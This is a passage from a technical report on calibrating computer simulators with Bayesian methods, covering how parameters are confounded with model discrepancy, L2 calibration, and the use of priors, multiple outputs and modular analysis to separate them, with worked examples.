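A simplified version of the problem shows why the width stops shrinking. Suppose the engineers have unlimited measurements at an effort of 4 and none anywhere else. They know the output there is 2.167, so the efficiency is (2.167 − δ) / 4. If they know nothing else about the efficiency and believe δ is around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, their estimate is 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.1. More measurements at the same effort would change neither number. This is the two-normals example again, with a vague prior on θ.

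The estimate is also off-centre, because positive and negative discrepancies are equally likely under the prior, and small ones are more likely than large ones. With the true efficiency, the discrepancy is negative at every effort and reaches −0.433 at an effort of 4. With an efficiency of 0.565, it is +0.054 at an effort of 1, +0.052 at an effort of 2 and −0.093 at an effort of 4. These smaller discrepancies on both sides of zero are more probable under the prior, so the wrong efficiency has a higher posterior probability than the true one.

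*Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* states the broader condition that inferences about θ under the Kennedy-O'Hagan model are generally correct only when the discrepancy is a Gaussian process with mean zero that doesn't depend on the simulator's inputs. Friction doesn't meet this condition, because it always reduces the output, and reduces it more at higher efforts. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only after they gave the discrepancy a more realistic prior, using facts such as that nothing is lost at zero effort.

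The discrepancy term still makes the analysis more honest. Instead of reporting 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, the engineers report a wide range that reflects some of their ignorance. But as O'Hagan says, the wide range isn't very helpful to someone who wants to know the efficiency.

### Prediction inside and outside the data

Prediction within the range of the data works much better. At an effort of 1.5, the machine produces 0.907 units of work. The straight line fitted to unlimited data at efforts between 0.1 and 4 predicts 0.848, with a stated uncertainty of zero. O'Hagan finds, however, that prediction at this effort is possible with the Gaussian-process term and improves with more data.

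Tuo and Wu (2017) support this theoretically in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*. They had earlier found examples in which the method gave unreasonable parameter estimates, but here they prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, its predictions still converge on the real response as data accumulate.

More measurements don't help at an effort of 6, because they all lie between 0 and 4. O'Hagan describes the prediction at 6 as acceptable but says it gets worse at higher efforts, where the correction fades and only the calibrated simulator is left.

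The method gives a wide range for such predictions, but O'Hagan warns that it may not be wide enough. The line fitted to efforts below 4 has small errors there, so an analyst would probably choose a discrepancy variance too small to allow for the much larger errors at high efforts.

It may seem that knowing the true efficiency would fix this. By itself, it makes the predictions worse:

| | Effort 6 | Effort 20 |
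| --- | --- | --- |
| Real output | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Line with the best-fitting efficiency, 0.565 | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Line with the true efficiency, 0.65 | 3.9 | 13.0 |

The best-fitting efficiency is too low because it partly accounts for friction, which brings the model's predictions closer to the real output at high efforts. Correcting the efficiency without modelling friction makes those predictions worse. O'Hagan therefore says that good extrapolation requires everything needed to learn θ, plus good prior knowledge of the discrepancy outside the range of the data, which he calls "seriously challenging".

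### A falling ball

Because the value of gravity is known, it can be used for a test on real measurements. In *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation*, Soleimani, Barbillon and colleagues (2026) analyse a high-speed recording of a falling basketball. Their simulator is the formula for free fall without air resistance, height = h₀ − ½gt², with the starting height h₀ and gravity g as parameters. Air drag slows the real ball.

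Their aim is to find out whether and where the simulator needs a discrepancy term. They treat each measurement as coming either from the simulator plus noise or from the simulator plus discrepancy plus noise, and estimate the share of each kind. In some fits they also apply a threshold, which switches the discrepancy off wherever it is smaller than 0.3 metres. Three of their fits to the same recording give very different accounts of it:

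| Fit | Gravity (m/s²) | Starting height (m) | Estimated discrepancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity fixed, no threshold | 9.8 | about 49 | Negative early, positive late |
| Gravity fixed, threshold | 9.8 | about 46.6 | Near zero early, then growing |
| Gravity estimated, threshold | about 8.21 | about 46.35 | Essentially zero throughout |

In the first fit, the starting height is too large and a negative discrepancy cancels the excess. Soleimani and colleagues conclude that the data mainly identify the sum of the starting height and the discrepancy. The second fit agrees best with the physics, because drag matters little at first and more as the ball speeds up. They had to supply both the value of gravity and the threshold to get this fit.

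The third fit accounts for the drag by lowering g by 16%, and it includes no discrepancy. This works because a ball slowed by air resistance falls much like a ball under weaker gravity. If nobody knew the value of g, this would look like a successful calibration, with a simple formula, a good fit and no sign of missing physics.

### Noise, size and correlation length

The error terms are also confounded with each other. Analysts usually have to estimate the discrepancy's variance, its correlation length and the noise variance from the same residuals they use to estimate θ.

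The correlation length determines what the discrepancy can be mistaken for. With conditions rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Soleimani and colleagues describe three cases. Below a length of about 0.1, the discrepancy is so jagged that it is hard to distinguish from measurement noise. Between 0.2 and 0.5, it is usually distinct enough to identify. Above about 0.5, it is a slow trend that a change in θ may be able to reproduce.

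To see how much this matters, they simulated falling balls with a known discrepancy, generating 50 datasets of 45 measurements at each of ten correlation lengths from 0.01 to 0.9. The fits recovered gravity and the starting height well at every length, but the estimates of the noise and of the discrepancy's size and correlation length varied much more.

The simulations gave good estimates of gravity, while the real ball gave 8.21, because the discrepancies were different. In the simulations, they came from the same kind of zero-mean Gaussian process that the fit assumed. They were as likely to push the estimate of gravity up as down, so the errors tended to cancel over 50 datasets. Air drag always slows the real ball, so repeating the experiment wouldn't cancel its effect.

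The scattered estimates of the other three quantities could have come from a fault in the software or from the difficulty of estimating the discrepancy itself. Soleimani and colleagues ruled these out with an oracle test, in which they gave the fitting procedure the true discrepancy at all 45 points. It then only had to work out which size and correlation length had produced that curve. They ran the test in three versions, again with 50 datasets:

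- When the procedure estimated both the size and the correlation length, the estimates were widely scattered. Datasets with a short estimated length tended to have a small estimated size, and datasets with a long one tended to have a large size.
- When they fixed the ratio of noise variance to discrepancy variance at its true value, the estimates of the correlation length clustered tightly around the truth.
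- When they fixed the correlation length at its true value, the estimates of that ratio clustered around the truth.

The procedure also recovered the noise variance reasonably well when given the true discrepancy. The remaining trade-off is therefore between size and correlation length, and knowing the discrepancy exactly at every measured point does not remove it.

The covariance function explains it. In this test, the correlation between two points a distance d apart is exp(−d/γ), where γ is the correlation length. If the discrepancy has variance σ², the difference between its values at the two points has variance

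2σ² (1 − exp(−d/γ)) ≈ 2σ²d/γ when d is small

Doubling both σ² and γ leaves the approximation unchanged. For example, with 45 evenly spaced measurements about 0.023 apart, the difference between neighbours has a variance of 0.0146 when σ² = 0.1 and γ = 0.3, and 0.0149 when σ² = 0.2 and γ = 0.6. A single curve of 45 points can't reliably distinguish the two pairs of values.

The two pairs of settings give nearly the same predictions between neighbouring measurements, but their predictions diverge outside the range of the data. At 0.5 beyond the last measured point, the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 0.31 under the first pair and 0.40 under the second, even if its values at all the measured points are known exactly.

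The trade-off also affects the estimate of θ. In the two-normals example, the split between θ and δ depended entirely on their prior variances. Estimating the variance of δ from the data does not reliably remove that dependence, because the oracle test shows that the data may determine the variance poorly even when δ is known. Kennedy and O'Hagan's staged fit leaves uncertainty about that variance out of its stated range for θ.

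## Can the problem be removed by redefining the right parameter value?

Field data determine only the sum of the simulator and the discrepancy, so on their own they can't reveal a true θ. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, therefore choose a target that the data can determine. They define the right value as the one that brings the simulator closest to reality over the range of interest:

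θ_L2 = the θ that minimises ∫ (reality(x) − η(x, θ))² dx

The name θ_L2 comes from the L2 norm, the square root of the integral of a squared function. If a new x is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, θ_L2 also gives the smallest expected squared error for predictions from the simulator alone. Unlimited data would reveal the true curve across the range, which is enough to calculate the integral of the squared difference between reality and the simulator for every θ. θ_L2 is therefore identifiable as long as only one θ minimizes that integral.

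### What the Kennedy-O'Hagan estimate converges to

Tuo and Wu then ask whether the Kennedy-O'Hagan method finds θ_L2. To make the question tractable, they simplify the method by using maximum likelihood instead of the Bayesian analysis. They also assume that the simulator takes little compute to run, the measurements have no noise, and the discrepancy has a known correlation function (with the scale factor set to 1).

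As measurements fill the range, this simplified estimate converges, but generally to a different value from θ_L2. It converges to the θ whose discrepancy is smallest by another measure, which penalises roughness as well as size. Tuo and Wu call this inconsistency. Their example has three candidate simulators, which they compare at 11 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. The typical errors below are root-mean-square values worked out from their figures:

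| Candidate | Shape of its discrepancy | Typical error | Penalty in the likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | One gentle hump | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| Second | One slow swing through zero | 3.2 | 57.9 |
| Third | Two full waves | 0.71 | 17,979 |

The third simulator is far more accurate, but maximum likelihood selects the first because of the correlation function, exp(−(x − x′)²), which gives points 0.2 apart a correlation of 0.96. If the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 1, its values at neighbouring points typically differ by about 0.28. The third simulator's errors change by as much as 1.18 from one point to the next, which is extremely improbable under this prior.

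Estimating the correlation length from the data didn't help, because the likelihood was still highest for the first simulator. The ranking was correct when Tuo and Wu fixed the correlation length at less than half its original value. They also prove that the estimate converges to θ_L2 if the correlation length shrinks at a suitable rate as data accumulate, but they have no rule for choosing the length when the number of measurements is fixed.

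Whether the first simulator is a bad choice depends on the purpose of the fit. Someone who will use the simulator without a correction should take the third. But Tuo and Wu acknowledge that the Kennedy-O'Hagan method can still predict well, because it favours a simulator with a smooth discrepancy, which is easier to estimate from a few points and correct than a wavy one.

The proof also has limits. Based on rough calculations, Tuo and Wu expect the result to hold with a prior on θ, but they say the simplified estimate may not converge at all when measurements are noisy.

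### Computing the L2 estimate

Tuo and Wu (2015), in *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models*, extend the approach to noisy data. The calculation has two steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the field data, ignoring the simulator. The fit minimises the average squared residual plus λ times a roughness penalty, and cross-validation chooses λ.
2. Find the θ that minimises the integrated squared distance between this curve and the simulator, or an emulator if the simulator is slow.

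Ordinary least squares skips the first step and minimises the squared residuals directly. If the measured conditions are a uniform random sample from the range, it also converges to θ_L2, but with a larger variance unless the simulator is perfect, because a random sample may include too many points where the simulator is too low, which pulls the estimate up. Fitting the curve first lets the second step give every part of the range its proper weight.

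With normally distributed noise, the two-step estimate is semiparametrically efficient. As *Adjustments to Computer Models via Projected Kernel Calibration* (2017) explains, this means no regular estimator of θ_L2 has a smaller variance in large samples. But efficiency doesn't show that θ_L2 is the right target. *Sobolev Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models* (2024) proves the same property for another calibration estimator.

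Tuo and Wu compared the methods on an invented system whose true curve is exp(x/10) sin x, for x between 0 and 2π. They took 51 evenly spaced measurements, with a noise variance of either 0.1 or 1, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. No θ makes their simulator match the curve, and the closest fit is at θ = −0.1789. For comparison with the other two methods, they used a maximum-likelihood version of Kennedy-O'Hagan. The table gives the average estimates, with standard deviations in brackets:

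| Method | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 calibration | −0.1792 (0.0027) | −0.1773 (0.071) |
| Least squares | −0.1770 (0.0027) | −0.1684 (0.106) |
| Kennedy-O'Hagan | −0.1224 (0.0072) | 0.0034 (0.324) |

The comparison favours L2 calibration because it scores every method against the L2 target, −0.1789. The Kennedy-O'Hagan method estimates a different quantity, so its estimate is expected to differ from that target. But its average estimate also moves from −0.12 to about zero when the noise increases, although the system and the simulator haven't changed. At θ = 0.0034, the simulator's typical error is 1.01, compared with 0.58 at the best value.

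All three methods did well, however, when Tuo and Wu used a simulator that matched the curve exactly at θ = −1. With the larger noise variance, the Kennedy-O'Hagan method had about half the mean squared error of the other two (0.047 against 0.091).

### Bayesian versions

Gu and Wang object that L2 calibration gives a single estimate without allowing for uncertainty about the parameter, and that it doesn't model the discrepancy, so it loses a correction that often improves predictions. Several statisticians have tried to keep the Bayesian treatment of uncertainty and the discrepancy model while aiming for θ_L2 or a value close to it.

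Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, starts from a fact about minima. At θ_L2, a tiny change in θ can't reduce the integrated squared discrepancy, so its derivative must be zero:

∫ (∂η/∂θ)(x, θ_L2) δ(x) dx = 0

Mathematicians describe this by saying that the discrepancy is orthogonal to the simulator's gradient. The usual Gaussian-process prior allows discrepancies that violate the condition. For those discrepancies, θ can't be the best-fitting value, which contradicts its definition. Plumlee therefore replaces the prior's covariance function r(x, x′) with

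r(x, x′) − h(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ h(x′)

Here h(x) is the covariance, under the original prior, between the discrepancy at x and the integral above, and H is the variance of that integral. The new prior is the original prior with the integral forced to be zero. Since the gradient may depend on θ, the prior on the discrepancy now depends on θ too.

In Gu and Wang's example, the constant simulator's output is θ, so its gradient is 1 and the condition requires the discrepancy to average zero. With Plumlee's prior, θ must therefore be the average height of the curve. The 200 noise-free measurements determine that average almost exactly, whereas with the usual prior they were only weak evidence about θ.

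But that average usually isn't 0, the value Gu and Wang used to generate the data. When the correlation length equals the whole range, the average of a random discrepancy curve has a standard deviation of about 0.9. Plumlee's prior would therefore give a very precise estimate that is typically almost one unit from the original true value. The estimate is precise because the prior moves any constant part of the discrepancy into θ.

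Gu and Wang also change the prior on the discrepancy, but less strictly. Let Z be the integrated squared discrepancy, ∫ δ(x)² dx. An ordinary Gaussian process already implies a distribution for Z, and they replace it with one of their choice. To draw a discrepancy from their scaled Gaussian process, one first draws Z from the chosen distribution, then draws a Gaussian-process curve with that value of Z.

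A distribution that favours small values of Z penalises large discrepancies. Suppose adopting it multiplies the prior density by exp(−5Z), and two values of θ were equally probable beforehand. If one leaves a discrepancy with Z = 0.1 and the other leaves one with Z = 1, the first becomes exp(4.5), or about 90, times as probable. The data would otherwise have provided little evidence about which was better.

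Gu and Wang want the simulator to predict reasonably well by itself, and the simulator plus its correction to predict precisely. They argue that a calibration has failed if the calibrated simulator predicts much worse than it would with other parameter values. *General Bayesian L² calibration of mathematical models* (Overstall and McGree, 2022) gives another reason for penalising the size of the correction directly, which is that Plumlee's condition can also hold at a local minimum, where small changes in θ make the fit worse but a large change would make it better.

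Xie and Xu's projected calibration, which Overstall and McGree describe, places a Gaussian-process prior on the real process itself. Updating the prior with the field data gives a posterior over possible curves for that process. Each curve has its own best-fitting θ, and the distribution of these values is the posterior for θ. Xie and Xu proved that, under certain conditions, this posterior narrows to θ_L2 as data accumulate.

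Overstall and McGree do without a probability model for the data altogether. They replace the likelihood with a loss function ℓ(θ), which measures how badly the simulator fits:

posterior(θ) ∝ exp(−n ℓ(θ)) × prior(θ)

For n measurements, the loss ℓ can be either the integrated squared distance in the two-step method or the average squared residual in least squares. The loss has no natural scale, which is a problem because multiplying it by 10 leaves the best-fitting θ unchanged but makes the posterior about three times narrower when the prior is vague. Overstall and McGree set the scale by matching the large-sample behaviour of the likelihood ratio, a standard test statistic. This is simpler than modelling the discrepancy, but it does not correct the simulator's predictions.

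### The choice of range and weights

θ_L2 depends on which values of x the integral covers, just as the simple machine's best-fitting efficiency depended on the range of efforts. It also depends on how much each x counts. Plumlee allows for this by adding weights, so that errors in some regions matter more than errors in others. Even equal weights involve a choice, because spreading them evenly over x gives a different answer from spreading them evenly over log x.

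The dependence is acceptable for a tuning parameter, such as the divisor that turns a benchmark score into a production rate. For the four categories of GPT-5.1 figures at the start of the report, the divisor that minimises the squared errors in the predicted rates is about 340 if the categories have equal weights, and about 580 if errors on self-harm count ten times as much as the others. Neither number is the true divisor, but a developer who cares most about self-harm has a good reason to use 580 and can explain that reason to others.

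Few people could say how the choice of covariance function in the Kennedy-O'Hagan method affects the estimate of θ. Tuo and Wu's definition has the advantage of requiring a choice that is much easier to discuss, namely which conditions matter and by how much.

Uneven sampling can also weight the fit without anyone choosing the weights. If most of the measurements come from one part of the range, ordinary least squares mainly fits that part. The two-step method avoids this by fitting the curve first, though the curve will be less certain where there are few measurements.

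### When the parameter is physical

A physical parameter already has a true value, and θ_L2 can be far from it. Plumlee's example is a ball thrown downwards from a height of 8, with an initial velocity of −1, gravity of 10 and air resistance. The simulator ignores air resistance:

height = 8 + v₀x − (g/2)x²

where x is time, v₀ the initial velocity and g gravity. Between times 0 and 1, an initial velocity of −1.5 and gravity of 6 fit the real path better than the true values do. At time 1 the ball is at a height of 3.52. The wrong values predict 3.50 and the true values predict 2.00.

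The choice of time range matters here too. Suppose the initial velocity is known to be −1 and only gravity is unknown. The best-fitting gravity is then about 9.5 over the first 0.2 units of time, 8.8 over the first 0.5 and 7.5 over the whole unit. With enough data, L2 calibration would estimate any of these very precisely, and the stated uncertainty range around 7.5 would exclude 10.

Li and Xiong conclude that Tuo and Wu's definition is perfect for tuning parameters but in most cases can't accurately estimate physical ones. Plumlee doesn't distinguish between the two kinds and treats every parameter as a product of the real system, the simulator and the chosen loss function.

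Tuo and Wu defend the redefinition by arguing that the data don't determine the physical value, so no estimator could recover it from them. Redefining the target is a standard response when a parameter is unidentifiable. They also say they want to predict the real system, for which minimising the average error is a sensible goal.

This defence is correct about what the data can determine, and it is enough for someone who wants predictions within the range. But L2 calibration makes θ_L2 identifiable, not gravity, so it doesn't help someone who needs gravity itself, perhaps for a simulator of a heavier ball that air resistance hardly slows. The value of 7.5 includes the effect of drag on this ball over this length of time, so it would be wrong for the heavier one.

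### Fixing the average discrepancy

Li and Xiong keep the physical value, θ*, as the target and make it identifiable by adding an assumption to their decomposition of the discrepancy:

δ(x, θ) = α(x) + β(x)(θ − θ*)

They assume that the intrinsic part, α, has a known average over the range, c, and that the average of β, call it b, isn't zero. Averaging both sides over the range then gives

average discrepancy at θ = c + b(θ − θ*)

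Running the simulator at different values of θ and comparing it with the field data gives the left-hand side and b. If c is also known, θ* is the only unknown, and the equation has one solution.

Leaving c to be estimated doesn't work. Replacing θ* with another value, θ′, and adding β(x)(θ′ − θ*) to α(x) keeps the total discrepancy the same, as before. This changes the average of α by b(θ′ − θ*), which a fixed c rules out because b isn't zero. If c is unknown, it can change by the same amount, and no field measurement or simulator run can show which value is right.

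In Plumlee's example, with the initial velocity known and unlimited data from times 0 to 1, the equation becomes

gravity = 7.76 + 6c

where c is how much higher the real ball is, on average, than a simulator with the right gravity would put it. The true c is 0.374, which gives 10. A guess of 0.2 gives 8.96 and a guess of 0.5 gives 10.76. All the data go into the 7.76, and everything else depends on how well someone can guess the average effect of air resistance.

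Li and Xiong suggest choosing c from prior knowledge, for example a positive constant for a falling ball, since drag slows its fall. Without such knowledge they set c to zero, which here would give a gravity of 7.76, hardly better than the L2 value. They also suggest assuming a zero average only over a part of the range where the simulator is known to be more accurate. Using the first 0.2 units of time, when the ball is still slow, gives about 9.5. With several parameters, an analyst has to supply one known average for each.

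In Li and Xiong's numerical examples, their method estimated physical parameters better than existing methods did. But they acknowledge that different constants define θ* differently, and that the resulting value may not be the true one.

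## What extra information can separate them?

Li and Xiong's method could recover gravity from the path of a falling ball, but only if someone supplied the average effect of air resistance. Other ways of separating a parameter from the discrepancy also need information that more measurements of the same kind can't provide. Francom, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Elastic Bayesian Model Calibration*, say that the prior has to tightly constrain the parameter, the discrepancy or both. They mention priors that favour small, smooth discrepancy functions and priors that favour positive or monotone ones.

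### Knowing the shape of the discrepancy

The simple machine loses work to friction, which its straight-line simulator ignores. O'Hagan describes an analysis that restricts the Gaussian-process prior to discrepancies that meet four conditions, where δ′ is the slope of the discrepancy:

- δ(0) = 0: with no effort there is nothing to lose.
- δ′(0) = 0: the loss starts from nothing, so the machine converts the first small amount of effort at its full efficiency.
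- δ′(0.5) < 0 and δ′(1.5) < 0: at these efforts, the loss is growing.

The condition on the discrepancy's slope at zero effort is the most informative. At that point, the slope of the real output equals the efficiency plus the slope of the discrepancy. If the discrepancy's slope is zero, the efficiency equals the slope of the real output, 0.65, which we can estimate from measurements at low efforts. The first condition doesn't help identify the efficiency, because the simulator and the real machine both produce nothing at zero effort, whatever the efficiency.

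The negative slopes set a lower limit on the efficiency. At an effort of 0.5, the real output rises by 0.619 for each extra unit of effort. With any efficiency below 0.619, the discrepancy would have to rise at that point, which the prior rules out. This excludes 0.565, the best-fitting efficiency for efforts between 0.1 and 4.

Recovering the true efficiency, as Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan did, depends on the conditions being true. If the machine also had a slipping belt that wasted a tenth of any effort, however small, the output's slope at the origin would be 0.585, and the analysis would give that as the efficiency instead of 0.65. Recovery also depends on accurate measurements at low efforts, where small errors matter most. An error of 0.05 in the output changes the apparent efficiency by 0.5 at an effort of 0.1, but by only about 0.01 at an effort of 4.

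These conditions are less help with extrapolation, because none of them applies above an effort of 1.5, and the data stop at 4. At an effort of 6, the machine really produces 3.0 units of work. The next table shows how far different facts would take an engineer who had unlimited data up to an effort of 4:

| What the engineer knows | Output at an effort of 6 |
| --- | --- |
| The true efficiency, with no correction for friction | 3.9 |
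| The true efficiency, and that the loss never shrinks as effort rises | At most 3.47 |
| That each extra unit of effort adds no more work than the one before | At most 3.07 |

The last row doesn't use the efficiency. At an effort of 4, the machine produces 2.167 units and gains 0.451 per unit of effort, so two more units of effort can add at most 0.90. For this prediction, knowing how friction behaves beyond the data is more useful than knowing the correct parameter value.

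Such facts usually come from people who know the system. mogp-emulator's documentation recommends relying on expert judgement when there are too few observations to assess the discrepancy.

### Several outputs that share a parameter

Repeatedly measuring the machine's work output can't determine its efficiency, but measuring another quantity might. Arendt, Apley and Chen (2012) studied this approach using a simulator that predicts several outputs, all of which depend on the same θ.

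The two-normals example shows why it can work. There, θ and δ each had a prior variance of 1, and knowing their sum exactly still left θ with a variance of 0.5. Now suppose that a system has several outputs, each equal to θ plus its own discrepancy with a variance of 1, and that we know every output exactly. The variance of θ depends on how closely the discrepancies are related:

| Number of outputs | Unrelated discrepancies | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical discrepancies |
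| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

If the discrepancies in different outputs are unrelated, they average out, so enough outputs would determine θ. If their correlation is 0.5, the variance never falls below 0.33, however many outputs we add. If the discrepancies are identical, adding outputs doesn't help.

A simulator's predictions of different outputs of the same system are often wrong for the same reason. Suppose the engineers also measure the heat from the simple machine, and that all effort becomes either work or heat. The simulator predicts heat of (1 − efficiency) × effort. Friction turns work into heat, so the discrepancy for heat is the discrepancy for work with the opposite sign. An efficiency of 0.565 therefore fits the heat measurements as well as the work measurements, and the engineers learn nothing new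 about the true efficiency.

A second output is most useful when the simulator's known fault doesn't affect it, as with the first beam scan in the particle-accelerator example.

### Several systems with similar discrepancies

*Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (Spitieris and Seinsland, 2022) uses data from several similar individuals, such as patients or machines. A digital twin is a computer model of one such individual. Each individual has its own θ and its own discrepancy, but the analysis assumes that the θ values come from one population.

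They try two assumptions about the discrepancies. In the "common" version, every individual's discrepancy has the same variance and correlation length. In the "shared" version, each individual can have a different variance and correlation length, but these come from one distribution. In both versions, the discrepancy curves themselves can differ between individuals.

Pooling helps because a single curve gives little information about the process that produced it. In the 2026 oracle test, even knowing the exact discrepancy at 45 points was not enough to determine both its size and its correlation length. Ten individuals provide ten curves from which to estimate these settings, and better estimates narrow the range of plausible discrepancies and therefore of plausible values of θ.

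Their first test uses ten invented individuals. The real curve is 3.5 exp(−ux) + b, where u is the parameter of interest and b is an offset that differs between individuals. The simulator is 5 exp(−ux), so it has the wrong starting height and no offset. In the other two tests, the simulator predicts blood pressure from blood flow using two parameters, the resistance of the blood vessels and the compliance of the arteries (how easily they stretch). Doctors could use both to choose a treatment for high blood pressure, but can't measure either directly.

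Spitieris and Seinsland compared each pooled analysis with one that included a discrepancy but treated every individual separately. These are the average reductions in uncertainty about the parameters:

| Test | Parameter | Common version | Shared version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 invented individuals | Decay rate, u | 54% | 70% |
| 9 simulated patients | Resistance | 34% | 33% |
| 9 simulated patients | Compliance | 47% | 48% |
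| 8 real participants | Resistance | −1% | 1% |
| 8 real participants | Compliance | 60% | 59% |

The simulated patients' data came from a more complex model with a third parameter. Ignoring the discrepancy gave estimates of resistance and compliance that were too low. Including a discrepancy and analysing each patient separately gave ranges that included the true values, but one patient's range for resistance covered almost everything the prior allowed, from 0.5 to 3. Pooling the patients gave narrower ranges that still included the true values.

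The real participants each supplied data from two heartbeats. Their resistance was already well determined, so pooling could improve the estimates only a little. Pooling made the range for compliance much narrower, but nobody knows the participants' true compliance, so this test can't show whether the narrower ranges are right. Predictions for the next heartbeat offer some indirect support. The typical error in pressure was 9.15 with no discrepancy term, 2.98 with separate discrepancies, 2.69 in the common version and 2.61 in the shared version.

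However, prediction error is a poor guide to how well an analysis has estimated θ. For the invented individuals, this error was 0.34 whether or not the analysis pooled the data, even though pooling reduced the uncertainty about u by more than half.

Pooling should fail when every system has the same fault and the fault looks like a change in θ. In the invented example, the missing offset was always positive, yet the ranges still included the true values, probably because a constant offset doesn't look much like a different decay rate. Friction, however, looks a lot like lower efficiency. If a factory had a hundred simple machines, all with a true efficiency of 0.65 and the same friction, straight-line fits over the same range would give a hundred estimates near 0.565, and their close agreement wouldn't reveal the shared error.

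Independently measuring one machine's efficiency would help the engineers much more. If it were 0.65, they could calculate that the machine loses 0.433 units of work to friction at an effort of 4. Suppose a second machine produces 1.967 units at that effort. If it loses the same amount to friction, its efficiency is (1.967 + 0.433) / 4 = 0.6. This assumes more than Spitieris and Steinsland do, because the discrepancy itself has to be the same in both machines, not just its variance and correlation length.

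### Experiments on the simulator

Modellers can also learn about the discrepancy without field data, by altering the simulator and seeing how much its output changes. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, call the part that modellers can measure this way internal discrepancy and the rest external discrepancy. External discrepancy includes processes that the modellers left out or don't know about, and any experiments they had no time to run.

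Their procedure for internal discrepancy has four steps:

1. Choose a setting of the parameters.
2. Vary things that the simulator normally holds fixed, by amounts that reflect the modellers' uncertainty. For example, they might change the starting conditions, let a constant drift over time or use a more accurate equation solver.
3. Run the simulator with each variation. The average shift in the output estimates the bias of the internal discrepancy, and the spread estimates its variance.
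4. Repeat this at other parameter settings. If the results differ, build an emulator for the bias and variance.

They test it on a standard model of predators and prey, whose two populations rise and fall in cycles. The model's three parameters are the rates at which prey reproduce, the species interact and predators die. The "real" data come from a more complicated, random version, in which the rates change slowly over time and the populations start at 1,910 prey and 710 predators instead of the simulator's 2,000 and 800.

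The analysis starts with history matching, which discards parameter settings that can't plausibly reproduce the data. For each output, Goldstein and colleagues calculate

implausibility = |simulator − measurement| / √(discrepancy variance + measurement-error variance)

and reject any setting that scores above 3 on any output. At this stage they assume a cautious discrepancy of 15%. If the simulator predicts a population of 1,000, for example, the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 150 and the measurement error one of 50. A measurement of 1,400 gives an implausibility of 2.5, which is acceptable, but 1,500 gives 3.2. Of 750 settings, 60 survived a comparison with data from the first population peak.

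They then varied the starting populations and let the rates change over time, making 200 runs with both changes at each surviving setting. Uncertainty about the starting populations mattered most early on, while the changing rates sometimes mattered more later. In the setting they examined most closely, the total discrepancy was well below 15%, even after they added 2% for external discrepancy. The discrepancy varied a good deal between parameter settings, so a single average would have been misleading.

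The discrepancies were also strongly correlated across times and between the two species, some positively and some negatively. An analyst who treated them as unrelated would misjudge how much information the outputs give about the parameters.

The same correlations improve forecasts. Suppose the errors at the first and second peaks each have a standard deviation of 100, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If the first peak is 150 lower than the simulator predicted, the forecast for the second drops by 120 and its standard deviation falls from 100 to 60. In one of Goldstein and colleagues' runs, the real first peak was lower and slightly earlier than predicted. Correcting for this gave a more accurate forecast of the second peak, which they had not used in the analysis. Across the 60 settings, the correction brought the forecasts closer to the real peak and made them less uncertain.

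Goldstein and colleagues say confounding is not an issue in their approach because they assess each source of uncertainty separately. They get the size of the discrepancy from simulator runs and expert judgement, so the field residuals no longer have to determine both that size and θ. But the judgement can be wrong, as it was when they gave the starting populations a standard deviation of 40 and the true values were 90 away, more than two standard deviations.

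The test was also favourable because the researchers varied the simulator's main faults, which were its starting populations and constant rates, although they made the rates change in a different pattern from the real one. A missing disease or second predator would have been external discrepancy, and varying these settings would not have revealed it. The simple machine has the same problem because its simulator contains no friction to vary, so engineers would have to think of adding it.

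Goldstein and colleagues suggest assessing external discrepancy by imagining a better simulator and asking how its output would differ. If the present simulator's output rises roughly as a + bx, the improved one might follow a* + b*x, with uncertain values of a* and b* centred on a and b. Unlike an error term of constant size, an uncertain b* allows the error to grow with x. The modellers still have to decide how uncertain b* is.

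### Controlling which data inform the parameter

In a full Bayesian analysis, every part of the model can affect every other part. Bayarri, Berger and Liu (2009), in *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models*, worry that this can give a suspect source of information too much influence on the others. They propose dividing the model into modules and limiting what passes between them. Kennedy and O'Hagan's staged fit was modular partly to save computation, but Bayarri, Berger and Liu use modules to keep a badly specified part of the model from distorting the rest.

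Suppose engineers have a trusted bench test of θ as well as field data that depend on both θ and δ. A full analysis uses both sources to estimate θ. A modular one calculates

p(θ | bench test) × p(δ | θ, field data)

The field data determine δ for each value of θ but can't change the estimate of θ. Statisticians call this cutting feedback. *Better together?* (2017) notes that WinBUGS, a widely used program for Bayesian analysis, has a function for it, and cites applications of modular methods in air pollution, epidemiology and drug research.

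The two-normals example shows what the cut changes. Let the bench test give θ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the field data show that θ + δ is exactly 2. An engineer who is too confident in the simulator gives δ a variance of only 0.25:

| | Full analysis | Cut analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of θ | 1.6 | 0 |
| 95% range for θ | 0.72 to 2.48 | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| Predicted sum | 2 | 2 |

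If θ is really 0, the full analysis excludes the true value and the cut analysis is centred on it. If θ is really 2, the full analysis does better and the cut analysis narrowly excludes the true value. The prediction is the same either way. Cutting feedback adds no information about θ, so it only helps when the engineers have good reason to trust the bench test more than their description of the discrepancy.

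Where to cut therefore matters. Another modular approach fits θ to the field data with no discrepancy term, holds it fixed, and then fits a discrepancy to the residuals. This also stops the discrepancy from feeding back into θ, but for the simple machine it would give an efficiency of 0.565 and treat that value as certain. Fixing θ this way is acceptable if θ is a tuning parameter but wrong if it is a physical one.

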